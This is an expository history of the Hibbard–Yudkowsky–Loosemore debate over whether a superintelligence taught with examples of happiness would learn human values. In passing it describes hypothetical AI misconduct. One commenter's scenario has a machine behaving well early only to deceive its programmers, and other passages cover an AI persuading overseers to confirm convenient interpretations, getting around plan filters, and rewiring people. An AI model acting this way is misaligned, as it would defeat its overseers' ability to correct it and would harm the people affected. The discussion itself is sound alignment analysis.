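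He inferred that a superintelligence would stay within the range of human opinion because it and human brains would both be reinforcement learners. That doesn't follow. In the same message, he complained that Yudkowsky had mistaken reinforcement learning for a particular algorithm, when it is a general way of stating a problem, and he counted natural selection and the scientific method as examples. Natural selection does not sort faces into happy and unhappy ones, so being a reinforcement learner cannot by itself explain why people sort them alike.

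The Dreyfus brothers had drawn a different lesson from the tank legend in 1992. They thought a network would share the human sense of how to generalize only if it shared the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialization. This condition is probably too strict, but people do have much in common before they start comparing labels, and a machine with a different origin would need something else to make its labels agree with theirs.

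Hibbard's other reason is his best argument in the exchange. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn the human consensus "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". Suppose the machine earns 1 for each label that people agree with and 0 for any other. Its best strategy for the three smileys is then to predict how people would label them. It could do this without having seen a smiley in training, because its knowledge of people, including their family albums and their disagreements over what counts as a good likeness, would give it the bias that the training photographs alone could not.

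That claim depends heavily on its "if", however. Intelligence helps the machine predict what people would say, but the designers have to make its reward depend on agreement with people. The 2001 design did not do this, because the later machine's reward came from a finished recognizer, regardless of whether anyone agreed with it.

In the emails, Hibbard listed six conditions for a fair test of his ideas. The first was that the machine recognizes humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does. Yudkowsky objected that "accurately" implies that the right answer is in the data, and he preferred "classify in the same way humans do". Hibbard agreed that this was better. To accept the reworded condition, Yudkowsky would have to grant at the outset that the machine has learned the human category, which is what he doubted.

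Hibbard also relied on shared judgment to identify happiness. On June 7 Robin Lee Powell, another participant, objected that the machine could find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognize the result as long-term life satisfaction. He said they look for an active life with love, meaningful work and curious conversation, and that the machine would learn to look for the same things. By this standard the violinist on the contentment drug is not happy, whatever she says. Yet in 2005 Hibbard had wanted to use people's own expressions of satisfaction. The two standards conflict if she says she is delighted with her life and her neighbors think she has wasted it, so the machine would need a rule for whose judgment to follow.

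Hibbard's list of the exchange ends with his message of June 15. Yudkowsky had already written that he needed to move on. When he returned to the subject in *Magical Categories*, he took up Hibbard's earlier remark about distinctions that are trivial to humans. He did not directly answer the argument from agreement, though he argued that the boundary of a concept like "smile" depends on human values. He had also declined to explain why he thought reinforcement learning inadequate for intelligence. He never estimated how likely a capable learner would be to include smileys in the category it learned. His examples establish that it could do so without a logical error, which is a weaker claim than the galaxy full of smileys suggests.

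### The two-layer revision

By 2006 Hibbard had changed his design. His 2004 paper on reinforcement learning proposed two learning processes that run side by side. The first learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and it receives a reward when the people it currently recognizes as human agree with it. The second learns how to act, and it receives a reward for human happiness as the first process currently recognizes it. The first process never becomes fixed, which Hibbard thought safer because intelligent machines would keep changing the world in which it had to work.

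In an email on June 7, Hibbard repudiated hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to criticize the 2004 paper instead. His reason, which had little to do with smileys, was that people might one day be happier in other physical forms, and a machine with a fixed idea of what a human looks like would stop recognizing them. He was not sure that the hard-wired version would inevitably fail, though he later said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 column.

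Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. He kept the 2001 quotation, which he thought clearer to outsiders, and mentioned the revision in a footnote. He objected that the revised machine has to recognize agreement, which has outward signs just as happiness does. He imagined tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" If the first process counts the speakers as people agreeing with it, it can get approval for any definition of happiness. In 2008 he imagined it getting approval for a definition based on hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. The second process would then earn its reward by making hydrogen.

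In his last message, Hibbard quoted the passage about the speakers but replied only that he had never claimed neural networks were adequate for intelligence. His design suggests a better answer, because it counts agreement only from the currently recognized set of humans. A speaker's chirping would not matter unless the speaker had joined that set. If the set begins with real people and they decide who joins, they will not admit the speakers.

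This works only if the machine consults them in time. Yudkowsky had explained on June 6 why it might not. While the machine is weak, it cannot make trillions of smileys, so nobody sees it do this and corrects it. By the time it can, he wrote, the smiling faces will outweigh people's "frantic frowns." Continual relearning is supposed to let people correct the machine at any time. But their corrections are rewards and penalties like any others, so they can be outweighed if the machine has already misclassified enough objects as people. To prevent this, the machine would have to ask about each new kind of thing before mass-producing it. Hibbard's description of the two processes includes no such rule.

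Asking first would stop the speakers but not the drug. Suppose the machine slips the drug into the water supply and then asks people whether they are happy. They are undoubtedly human, and they say yes. The first process learns from their answers that drugged people are happy, and the second keeps supplying the drug.

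## 2008 to 2012: Whether examples can convey the concept of happiness

*Magical Categories*, an essay Yudkowsky published in August 2008, raised a separate objection to learning values from examples. The 2006 emails had been about a learner that picks the wrong rule from the many that fit its labels. The essay adds that people often settle where a concept ends only when a new case forces them to. For example, nobody has to decide whether people who take a permanent contentment drug are happy until such a drug exists. The labels people gave earlier may therefore not contain the answer.

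### Borders that depend on values

Yudkowsky gives the example of someone sorting artworks by expression, who would say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard, who had in mind a machine with the power to rebuild the galaxy, found it just as obvious that a molecular smiley is not a smile. The sorter and Hibbard could agree on every fact and still answer differently, because they use the word "smile" for different purposes, and the purpose determines whether a likeness counts as a smile. Yudkowsky concluded that Hibbard excludes the smiley because he knows he doesn't want a machine to make smileys, even if excluding it doesn't feel to him like a decision.

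Yudkowsky called this an unnatural category, one whose boundary depends on the complicated values of whoever uses it. A commenter on the essay later pointed out that iron is different because it is a common pattern in nature and has a simple definition.

The smiley is a rather weak example, because people who know what the machine is for will agree at once that a smiley doesn't count as happiness. A learner that knew the purpose could presumably work this out too. The claim about values matters more in cases where people know the purpose and all the facts and are still unsure what counts.

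### What ancient Greece could not teach about Terri Schiavo

Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman, suffered severe brain damage in 1990. She could breathe, but her doctors saw no convincing sign that she was aware, and a feeding tube kept her alive. Her husband wanted to remove it, and her parents fought him in court for years. She died in 2005 after the courts sided with him.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns about life and death from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece, and asked whether it could then decide if switching off Terri Schiavo's life support was murder. In ancient Greece, anyone who permanently lost all awareness soon stopped breathing too. The rules "this body breathes" and "this person may wake up" therefore gave the same label to practically every picture, and whoever labeled the pictures never had to decide which rule mattered. Yudkowsky compared the labels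 to a shadow that the teacher's concept casts on the examples. A learner cannot recover a consideration that played no part in the labeling.

The designers can add a smiley to the training data and label it "not happy". Adding examples does not help in the same way with Schiavo, because the designers would first have to agree on how to label a picture of her, and her own family could not agree.

Some probability theory helps to determine how far this argument reaches. Let *A* be the values that the teachers drew on when they labeled the old cases, and let *B* be the further values they would need for the new one. The labels *D* depend on *B* only through *A*, so:

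P(*B* | *D*) = Σ<sub>*A*</sub> P(*B* | *A*) × P(*A* | *D*)

If *A* gives no information about *B*, then P(*B* | *A*) equals P(*B*), the whole sum equals P(*B*), and the learner learns nothing about *B* from the labels. Yudkowsky described this situation. But a person's values are usually related. For example, a doctor's views on when to stop treating a dying patient help predict what she would say about a feeding tube. Old labels can therefore carry some information about new questions, though pictures of living and dead Greeks carry very little.

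Yudkowsky's argument is strong against Hibbard's 2001 recognizer, which was to learn only from faces, voices and body language, but weaker against a learner that also knows how people reason about hard cases. Plato's *Republic*, for example, praises the physician Asclepius for refusing to prolong the lives of the incurably ill. A learner that had read it would know of at least one consideration that bears on the Schiavo case, even though the ancient Greeks had no feeding tubes.

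The contentment drug raises the same difficulty as the Schiavo case. Without the drug, people who feel content for years usually have something to be content about, so whoever labels the recordings does not need to decide whether happiness depends on the feeling or on the life.

### The two errors Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard

The essay attributes Hibbard's confidence to two mistakes. One is underestimating the complexity of concepts that people developed to serve something they value. People don't notice most of the considerations behind such a concept until they encounter a borderline case, and nobody can think of all the borderline cases. As a result, both the concept and the task of teaching it seem simpler than they are.

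The year before, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* had illustrated this with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and makes a specified outcome happen. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he specifies that she should end up as far as possible from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He wanted her alive, unhurt and preferably not terrified, and he would have liked the dog to survive too, but he would not have needed to tell a human rescuer any of this. Yudkowsky accepted that a finite description could capture all such judgments, but he did not expect it to be short.

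He called the other mistake anthropomorphic optimism. People use their own preferences when they search for a plan, so plans they would hate rarely occur to them, and they assume that no intelligent mind would choose one. The essay on wishes gives an example from biology. Some biologists expected selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding, because they had thought only of the solution they would have used themselves. When researchers tried it in the laboratory, the animals evolved to eat their own kind, especially immature females.

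These diagnoses explain how someone might underrate the problem, but they do not show that Hibbard's conclusion was wrong. They also fit his first email of 2006 better than his last, in which he relied on rewarding the machine for agreeing with people and so did not assume that it shared his preferences.

### A perfect detector of smiles

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky supposes that the machine successfully learns a concept that covers every human facial expression Hibbard would call a smile and excludes every one he wouldn't. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it is powerful, Yudkowsky writes, it "would rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies.

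Neither better examples nor a better learner would answer this argument, because the fault is in what the designers asked for. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter calls this kind of fault a philosophical failure, but he used the smileys to illustrate a technical one.

A commenter thought Yudkowsky had misjudged the machine's early motive. The smiles of a few programmers would add almost nothing to the number the machine could manufacture later. If it understood this, it would behave well mainly to keep the programmers from interfering, and it might even claim to have grasped the morality behind its training. On this account, the early good behavior is deliberate deception, and the programmers would learn even less from it than Yudkowsky had suggested.

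Hibbard could fairly reply that he wanted happiness and meant smiles only as evidence of it. If a perfect happiness detector replaced the smile detector, the copied faces would score zero. But a machine that maximizes the detector's output would still look for the easiest way to produce what it detects. If happiness means satisfaction with one's life, the easiest way may be to make people easier to satisfy.

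### The ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky discussed Hibbard's proposal again in a 2011 paper on complex value systems, which also appeared in a short conference version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. He wrote that, as far as he knew, Hibbard had still not abandoned it. Hibbard had kept the general idea but abandoned the 2001 version, as Yudkowsky had noted in his 2008 chapter.

In his 2011 paper, Yudkowsky accused Hibbard of imagining a ghost in the machine, meaning a mind inside the computer that reads its program, notices the author's mistakes, and does what the author must have wanted. Yudkowsky objected that no such mind exists. He had made the point more briefly in a June 2006 email that Hibbard keeps on his website: "The AI *is* the code." A machine will compare its goal with its makers' wishes only if something in its program makes it do so. This is also true of a learning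 machine, whose values are whatever the training procedure produced from the data.

Yudkowsky also thought the word "stupid" misled people. Calling a plan stupid often means only that it ranks low by the speaker's preferences. Someone who wants happy people would call filling the galaxy with smileys stupid, even though the plan is excellent by the standard of a recognizer that counts smileys.

Yudkowsky argued that adding an instruction to do what the programmers mean would not reliably fix this, because they have to write that instruction in code too and can get it wrong like any other. They would have to define who the programmers are, what counts as evidence of their meaning, and what to do when they disagree. Suppose they define "what we mean" as the interpretation they would confirm if the machine asked them. A machine that can talk anyone into anything could then choose a convenient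 interpretation and persuade them to confirm it, while running its code exactly as written. The programmers could add an instruction forbidding persuasion, but they would then have to define persuasion as well.

Yudkowsky's argument establishes that if the design leaves out a check for errors, the machine's intelligence will not supply one. It does not prove that nobody can write such an instruction, since people write plenty of correct programs. Nor does every part of the design have to be perfect, because a working check can catch an error elsewhere. Richard Loosemore later emphasized the idea of a machine that checks with its programmers.

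### What a learner that knows people could work out

One commenter on *Magical Categories* asked why the AI couldn't simply be exactly the same as Hibbard. If the border of a concept depends on a person's values, copying the person is one way to convey it. A copy would at least begin with the right responses to new cases, which labeled examples may fail to provide. Another commenter answered that people want something far more intelligent than Hibbard that still shares his values, and that he might well go insane if he could rewrite his own mind. Copying him leaves open what happens to his values as the copy grows more intelligent.

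Another reader accepted Yudkowsky's general point but called the smileys one of the stupidest examples he could have chosen. This reader suggested a drug in the water supply that makes everyone profoundly content in a highly undesirable way. The drug is a better example because, on some theories of happiness, a machine that used it would have made no mistake.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave the most substantial reply. He agreed that maximizing happy faces was too shallow a goal. But he thought intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence would know the difference between smiling faces and happy people. It might still fill the world with smiling faces if that was its goal, but it would not do so by accident.

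Legg's comment suggests a way to make the category learnable. The relevant question is the title of an April 2012 post, *Are Magical Categories Relatively Simple?*, and the answer depends on what the learner already knows. Many learners prefer simple rules, and one standard way to express this preference is to assign a prior probability proportional to 2<sup>−*L*</sup> to a rule whose description takes *L* bits. To use invented numbers, a learner that starts from raw pixels might need 1,000 bits to describe "upturned mouth" and 100,000 to describe "happy person", because it has to describe what a person is first. It would then favor the mouth by a factor of 2<sup>99,000</sup>, and no number of photographs that fit both rules would change that.

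Now suppose the learner has already studied people for other reasons, such as predicting what they will say and do. Its world model contains 32,768 concepts, including "upturned mouth" and "happy person". It can specify any one of them with 15 bits, since 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768, so the two rules start out equally likely. If each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, 15 labels are enough to find the right one. But the labels have to distinguish between the rules, as a label for the tired waiter with his fixed smile would.

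This is a good answer to the smileys, but it answers the claim about values only if the concept the designers need is among the 32,768. A model built to predict people will certainly contain "what people call happy" and "what people say when asked", but it may not contain "what people would call happy if they knew all the facts and had time to think". In the discussion with Legg, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect that it wouldn't. To manage people, a machine needs to predict what they will believe and do, often on the basis of false information. People never complete the ideal reflection, so its result doesn't affect their behavior and the machine doesn't need to work it out.

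Yudkowsky conceded in the same comment that the step from a predictive model of human reasoning to the idealized one might be short. His own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, depended on this, because it called for a machine to study people and work out what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. So he accepted that a machine could learn most of what it needs by observing people, but he did not think it would go on to the idealized model unless its designers had told it to.

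Other comments compared moral knowledge with mathematics. One reader argued that a machine good at everything else would also be good at moral reasoning, since nobody worries that a superintelligence will discover the wrong arithmetic. *Complexity of value*, a reference article on the idea that human values have no simple core, explains why the comparison may fail. People evolved to solve the problems of hunter-gatherers and later worked out general relativity, because finding the truth takes much the same skills in every field. But if values have many independent parts, a machine that behaves well in three kinds of situation may behave badly in a fourth that involves a different part. However, what people value is a fact about the world, so a machine that is good at finding the truth can investigate it like any other fact. If values are complex, that investigation will take longer, and a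 handful of labels will be a poor substitute for it.

Later work on games has weakened one of the essay's analogies. Yudkowsky asked why nobody programs a chess player by running a neural network over winning and losing sequences of moves, and he dismissed the idea as a hope from the 1950s. DeepMind later trained a network for its Go program AlphaGo on expert games and then on games against itself. That network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a solid amateur-level program, without looking ahead. Yudkowsky had evidently underestimated how much a network could learn from examples. But the rules of Go determine who has won in every position, including positions nobody has seen, and there are no such rules for determining what counts as happiness.

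The essay could also be clearer about where the difficulty lies. Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem is communication, which a reader could take to mean that the machine will never understand what people want. In May 2024 he added a note to the essay on wishes to reject that reading. He said that his point about complexity concerned what designers have to put into a machine's goal, and that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human values. Human values can be easy for a machine to predict but hard to put into its goal only if that goal is separate from its world model, as in Hibbard's 2001 design.

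### Hibbard's position from 2012

Hibbard set out his later views in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), a correspondence with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. He maintained that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence is intelligent enough to learn human values. People learn what those close to them value, he wrote, and human values are part of the world that such a machine will model. He also pointed out that coherent extrapolated volition relied on the same assumption.

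Hibbard's best argument was an analogy with language. Linguists had spent generations writing rules of grammar, but programs based on those rules worked worse than programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real speech and writing. Hibbard thought the same would be true of values, because people cannot write down rules that accurately describe their own behavior. Ordinary language is a more promising source for learning values than labeled smiles, since it contains people's arguments about new cases as well as their verdicts on old ones. Language models have since provided a direct test of this approach.

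Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn and maximize human values to making the first atomic bomb "explode in the shape of an elephant". He also doubted that anyone knew what "learn human values and maximize their satisfaction" meant. For example, he asked whether "human" includes infants born without most of their brain, heavily augmented people, or copies of human minds running on computers. Like the question raised by Schiavo's case, these questions need answers before Hibbard's design can count anyone's happiness.

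Hibbard argued that the machine would at least avoid human extinction under a broad range of ways to combine people's values, because every reasonable person considers extinction the worst possible outcome. Muehlhauser answered that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that many think extinction would be better than the status quo if it came without much suffering. Hibbard then changed his description of extinction from "maximally" negative to "nearly maximal" and withdrew the word "broad". He admitted that he had no proof of a technical solution and said that he and Muehlhauser disagreed because their intuitions differed. He worried more that a machine would faithfully serve a few powerful people than that it would misunderstand everyone.

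In September 2012, two months after the correspondence ended, Hibbard published his note on the error in the 2001 column. By 2008 he had expressed the idea as a social contract, in which any mind with much more than normal human intelligence must value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. In the note, he conceded that an AI built this way would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. The admission covers his publications of 2001, 2004 and 2008, and he described the error as an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning.

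In the note, Hibbard repeated that the claim about tiny smiling faces was wrong and added that it was now "moot". In effect, he accepted the argument about the perfect detector, with life satisfaction in place of smiles, but still rejected the argument about misclassification. The claim is moot as an objection to the design he had given up, but his new designs also need to recognize people and what they value, so the question of how a machine learns where a category ends still applies.

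One of those designs was the model-based utility function, which scores the machine's model of the world. Hibbard considered it a solution to "wireheading", in which a machine tampers with its own senses or reward signal. Others took up the approach. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a chapter by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, cites Hibbard for utility functions that assign value to states of affairs rather than to rewards.

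The contentment drug involves no such tampering. The violinist exists and is satisfied, and an accurate model will represent her that way. To penalize the drug, the utility function must score her satisfaction by a standard the drug has not changed. The designers could have it use the values people hold now, before the machine has altered anyone. Before she was drugged, the violinist would presumably have objected to ending up on the sofa. But people also change their values for good reasons, by reading, arguing and growing up, and a machine that always used their earlier values would treat those changes as damage. It would need to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, and people also disagree about where to draw that line.

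Hibbard's own answer was the conference paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, which defines an AI agent mathematically and argues that the agent avoids the known types of risk to humans. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, awarded the paper a prize for the best AI safety paper at the December 2012 conference and made Hibbard a research associate that month.

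## 2012 to 2015: Loosemore's charge that the feared machine is incoherent

In the year that Hibbard gave up his design, Richard Loosemore, who designed AI systems and worked at Wells College in New York State, took up an objection Hibbard had made in 2006. Hibbard had argued that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could not confuse a smiley with a human face. He was defending one proposal, but Loosemore attacked every story in which a machine with a kindly goal does something monstrous.

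In 2012, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure and motivation. Loosemore published an essay the same year, "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", and expanded its argument into *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In the paper, he gave the feared machines mocking names. He called Marcus's machine the Maverick Nanny and Yudkowsky's the Smiley Tiling Berserker. The Gobbling Psychopath was his name for the machine described by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued in 2008 that a goal-driven machine will resist being switched off and will take whatever resources it can use, unless its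 designers take special precautions.

### Too confused to be dangerous

In 2012, Loosemore complained that his opponents had imagined an AI that could outwit the human race and yet think it was making people happy while everyone begged it to stop. To make that mistake, the machine would have to miss the point of much of human literature, which is full of people who get the pleasure they wanted and are miserable.

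In 2013, Loosemore asked why a machine that misunderstood an instruction to be friendly would be confused about nothing else. He was not claiming that a machine too dumb to understand the instruction must be too dumb to do harm. But a machine that wants to stop people from pulling its plug has to make many subtle judgments about them, and he saw no reason why it should get all of those right and the instruction wrong. The longer version of the 2014 paper, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), adds that such a machine had probably behaved like this throughout its "childhood", in which case it could never have become superintelligent.

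This is a good argument about mistakes of fact. A machine that takes everything people tell it literally will misread guards, bankers and programmers alike, and it won't achieve much. But the Nanny does not need to be wrong about people. Knowing that they hate the drip helps it, because it can expect resistance and hide the plan until it is ready. It has a reason to correct false beliefs about people, since they would hinder its plan, but no similar reason to correct its goal. Loosemore therefore had to show that the drip plan was a mistake by the machine's own standards.

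Part of this disagreement is about the word "intelligence". Shane Legg and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter had defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the Nanny is highly intelligent by that definition. Loosemore considered the definition a trick and thought the word should refer to the kind of intelligence people have. One reader suggested in 2015 that everyone could agree to call the Nanny very clever but not very wise. That would settle the wording, but the machine would still be dangerous.

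### The doctrine of logical infallibility

The 2014 paper tries to find the contradiction inside the machine. Its argument has five steps:

1. The machine knows that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts have unclear edges, its probabilities contain errors, and new information may overturn what it believes. It also has to cut its searches short, so its conclusions can depend on where it stopped.
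2. Its programmers tell it that the drip plan results from an error in its design, and the evidence that they are right is overwhelming.
3. It goes ahead anyway.
4. It therefore treats its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the doctrine of logical infallibility.
5. The doctrine contradicts what the machine knows about itself, and no coherent intelligence could tolerate such a contradiction.

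The IEET version adds that a contradiction spreads through a logical system until the whole system fails. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any Q, and if P is also false, then Q must be true. Loosemore expected the contradiction to paralyze the machine before it became a threat.

Loosemore thought his opponents had openly endorsed the doctrine of infallibility. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* lists "literalness" among the features of any superintelligence, meaning that it decides by the mechanisms its designers built, not by the hopes they had. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was called the Singularity Institute until 2013.) Loosemore found a similar passage in Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter and called it a clear statement of the doctrine. But the doctrine concerns how sure a machine is of its conclusions,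 and a machine could take its goal completely literally and still doubt everything it believed.

Loosemore had a stronger objection to another passage. He quotes the FAQ as saying that even a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity" might rewire people to be happiest when sitting quietly in jars. He objected that benevolence does not involve doing things to people violently against their will. He was right about that wording, since a machine that does this was not successfully designed to be benevolent. The FAQ now reads "superficially benevolent motivations", which removes the contradiction because a goal can look kind to its designers and turn out not to be.

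### Doubting a belief and doubting a goal

In 2015 Loosemore posted *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a milder version of the paper, on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. In one section he asks whether anyone takes the doctrine seriously. In the thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reader replied that nobody does. According to this reader, Yudkowsky expected the machine to listen to the protests, believe them and understand that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake, but to carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted. Rob Bensinger had argued much the same in a 2013 essay. Another reader suggested that "value infallibility or goal infallibility" was a better name for what Loosemore had noticed.

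The usual formula for a planning machine makes the difference clear. The machine scores each possible action *a* in the light of its evidence *e*:

EU(*a* | *e*) = Σ<sub>*w*</sub> P(*w* | *a*, *e*) × U(*w*)

Here *w* is a possible outcome, P is the probability the machine assigns to it, and U is its value under the machine's goal. The evidence appears in P but not in U.

Suppose the Nanny's goal is to produce a certain brain state. To use invented numbers, a dopamine drip that works scores 100, one that fails scores 0, and helping people live well scores 60. At first the machine is 95 percent sure that the drip will work, so the plan is worth 95. An engineer points out that brains adapt to constant dopamine. The machine checks, lowers its estimate to 50 percent and drops the plan, which is now worth less than helping people live well. Later it invents a drug that avoids the problem, and the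 plan is worth 95 again. The engineer then says that nobody on the team meant this by happiness. The machine believes her completely, but U does not include what she meant, so the plan is still worth 95.

This machine accepts correction and recognizes that its reasoning can be wrong, since it gave up the plan as soon as somebody found a fault that mattered to its goal. Loosemore's third step can therefore be true without the fourth.

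A reader who had worked in numerical optimization gave an example that predates worries about superintelligence. George Dantzig, a pioneer of the field, once tried to compute his ideal weight-loss diet, and the computer prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar, which solved the problem exactly as he had written it. His wife Anne, who would have had to buy the vinegar, could laugh at the recipe instead of following it, but nobody has that chance when a machine carries out its own plans.

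Loosemore answered that his critics had misread him, and that the doctrine was only a label for the behavior they themselves predicted. He asked them to imagine a superintelligent gardener whose goal is to pick strawberries. A fault in its planning makes it certain that it must use a flamethrower. It knows that the strawberries will reach the kitchen as smears of charcoal, hears the cooks protesting, and even knows that bad programming is to blame. Loosemore argued that if it goes ahead, it acts as though it believes its planning is always right, and he counted that as an implicit belief.

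The gardener is incoherent because charcoal is useless to a machine whose goal is to get strawberries. Any competent planner would notice that the plan defeats its own goal and choose another. But the Nanny's drip does achieve the Nanny's goal of producing a certain brain state, so only people who wanted something else have a reason to object. The two cases would be alike only if Loosemore gave the Nanny the goal its programmers intended, and his opponents thought that putting this goal into a machine was the hard part.

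Acting against advice also does not imply believing that the advice is wrong. A patient who smokes on the hospital steps does not think that cigarettes are harmless. An agent can know that its reasoning may be mistaken and still act on it without contradiction, as people do when they cross a road.

Participants in the same discussion distinguished terminal goals, which a machine pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, or subgoals. One reader accepted that a machine would revise an instrumental goal that stopped working but saw no reason for it to revise a terminal one. Loosemore called the distinction artificial. If it mattered, he said, designers could make friendliness an instrumental goal under a long, vague and generous terminal goal that included language about not going to extremes. The reader replied that this was close to telling the designers to "do it right".

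Loosemore also claimed that his opponents were changing the rules. Their scenarios begin with designers who have done their best to make a machine friendly, so nobody may argue that the designers might forget an obvious safeguard. Another reader replied that the scenarios only illustrated a large number of possible failures, and that designers could not list them all. Loosemore answered that these failures all had the same cause, a machine that could not apply a large amount of context to its plans, and that a machine with this ability would avoid them all. His case therefore came to depend on how someone might build such a machine.

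### Would the machine ask first?

Loosemore thought an obvious safeguard was to make the machine check with its programmers before it acts. In 2011 Yudkowsky had called this a good idea but warned that a machine might satisfy its programmers by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found the warning absurd, because the machine would have to check with them about the rewiring too, and they would say no. He thought Yudkowsky had quietly assumed that the machine could skip any instruction when skipping it was more efficient. In the 2015 version he called this the "Efficiency Trumps All" directive and said that designers could give efficiency a lower priority.

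The two men had different designs in mind. Yudkowsky's machine maximizes the programmers' satisfaction with its code. Rewired programmers may be more satisfied than any others, so rewiring them fulfills this goal, and the priority of efficiency makes no difference. Loosemore's machine must ask before it acts. He was right that a machine that follows this rule would not rewire anyone before asking, and the rule improves on Yudkowsky's example.

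MIRI's FAQ argues that if designers add such a rule as a filter on the machine's plans, the machine has a motive to get around it, because the filter blocks plans that would serve its goal. The FAQ accepts that the machine has no such motive if the rule is part of the goal, but adds that the words in the rule then have to mean the right thing. For example, if "harm" means pain, the machine could obey a rule against harm by rewiring people so that they can't feel pain.

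Loosemore's rule has the same difficulty, because a machine that makes thousands of decisions a minute cannot ask about all of them. In the 2015 discussion he suggested that it consider whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them, and consult a sample of people about the forceful plans. A reader pointed out that psychological manipulation can be done with words alone, so the machine would need a concept of force that matched the human one even in strange cases. Loosemore replied that a machine with enough context would recognize manipulation as forceful because it involves deception, which people associate with harm.

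That might well be true of lies, but suppose the machine sells the permanent contentment drug at a fair price, with an accurate leaflet. The violinist reads the leaflet, thinks about it for a day and buys the drug after a bad concert. The machine has neither forced nor deceived her, so the rule does not require it to consult anyone.

### Two ways to build a mind

Loosemore believed that his opponents took these scenarios seriously because they had only one kind of machine in mind, which he called "canonical logical AI". Each of its basic units, which he called atoms, stands for something in the world, and a programmer can say what it means. Rules of logic combine the atoms into statements that have a degree of truth. A separate part of the machine holds its goals as statements of the same kind, breaks them into subgoals and chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

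In what Loosemore called "swarm relaxation", no such list exists. Many of the atoms mean nothing by themselves, and each has its own machinery for reacting to the others. The system reaches a conclusion by parallel weak constraint relaxation, in which the atoms keep adjusting to one another until as many as possible fit together. "Weak" means that the system can violate any one constraint if enough others outweigh it. He took the idea from research on neural networks in the 1980s. He counted about seven billion working examples of general intelligence of this kind, all of them people, and none of the logical kind.

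In a simple version, each atom *i* is either on (1) or off (0). It switches on if the weighted sum of its neighbors' states is positive:

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1 if Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> *s*<sub>*j*</sub> > 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose an atom stands for the idea that the drip would make people happy. A dictionary that defines happiness as pleasure supports the idea with a weight of 3. Five other atoms oppose it with a weight of 1 each: people beg not to have the drip, it takes force to attach it, patients abandon everything they cared about, novelists describe such lives as horrors, and the programmers say no. The sum is −2, so the atom switches off. It would still switch off if one objection were missing, because the sum would be −1. A logical machine that relied on the dictionary alone would have attached the drip.

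Loosemore expected a machine's motives to work in this way too, and a reader who defended part of his case thought that this explained the whole disagreement. MIRI assumes that a machine's goals are separate from its knowledge, so it asks how knowledge about happiness would ever affect them, while Loosemore assumes that everything is connected and asks what could prevent that knowledge from affecting the goals. One of his critics agreed that there might be little risk if the same software both understood human values and carried out plans.

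But using a single web for both understanding and action does not guarantee that the machine will be kind. The machine can give great weight to people's begging not to have the drip when it predicts what they will do, and no weight when it decides what to do itself. A torturer, who has the same kind of brain as a nurse, uses his understanding of pain in this way. The machine will be kind only if the right weights connect its understanding to its actions, and Loosemore's description of the architecture does not determine those weights.

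### What flexible goals would secure

In the 2015 discussion, Loosemore responded to the worry that the weights might be wrong. He argued that a bad decision would require most of the constraints involved, probably thousands, to fail independently and at the same time. If a thousand constraints each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the chance that at least half were wrong at once would be less than one in 10<sup>220</sup>.

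This calculation holds only if the constraints are independent. A machine that learned them all from the same source may get them wrong together. If it learned from people's approval, and people approve of whatever makes them feel good at the time, every constraint about happiness will be biased towards feeling good, and a thousand of them will protect little better than one.

People are the only general intelligences of this kind that Loosemore could point to, and not all of them have kind goals. One reader observed that some of the world's seven billion people commit murder. Another listed conclusions that very intelligent people have reached, including that the state should sterilize people with unhealthy genes and that the human race should die out. Loosemore thought that a machine would reach such conclusions only if it had dropped the constraints against them. The reader replied that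 other constraints had outweighed them and that none had been dropped. If human brains can settle on such a wide range of goals, the architecture does not select the friendly ones. Most people's decency must also depend on what they inherit and how others raise them, and a machine would need some substitute for both.

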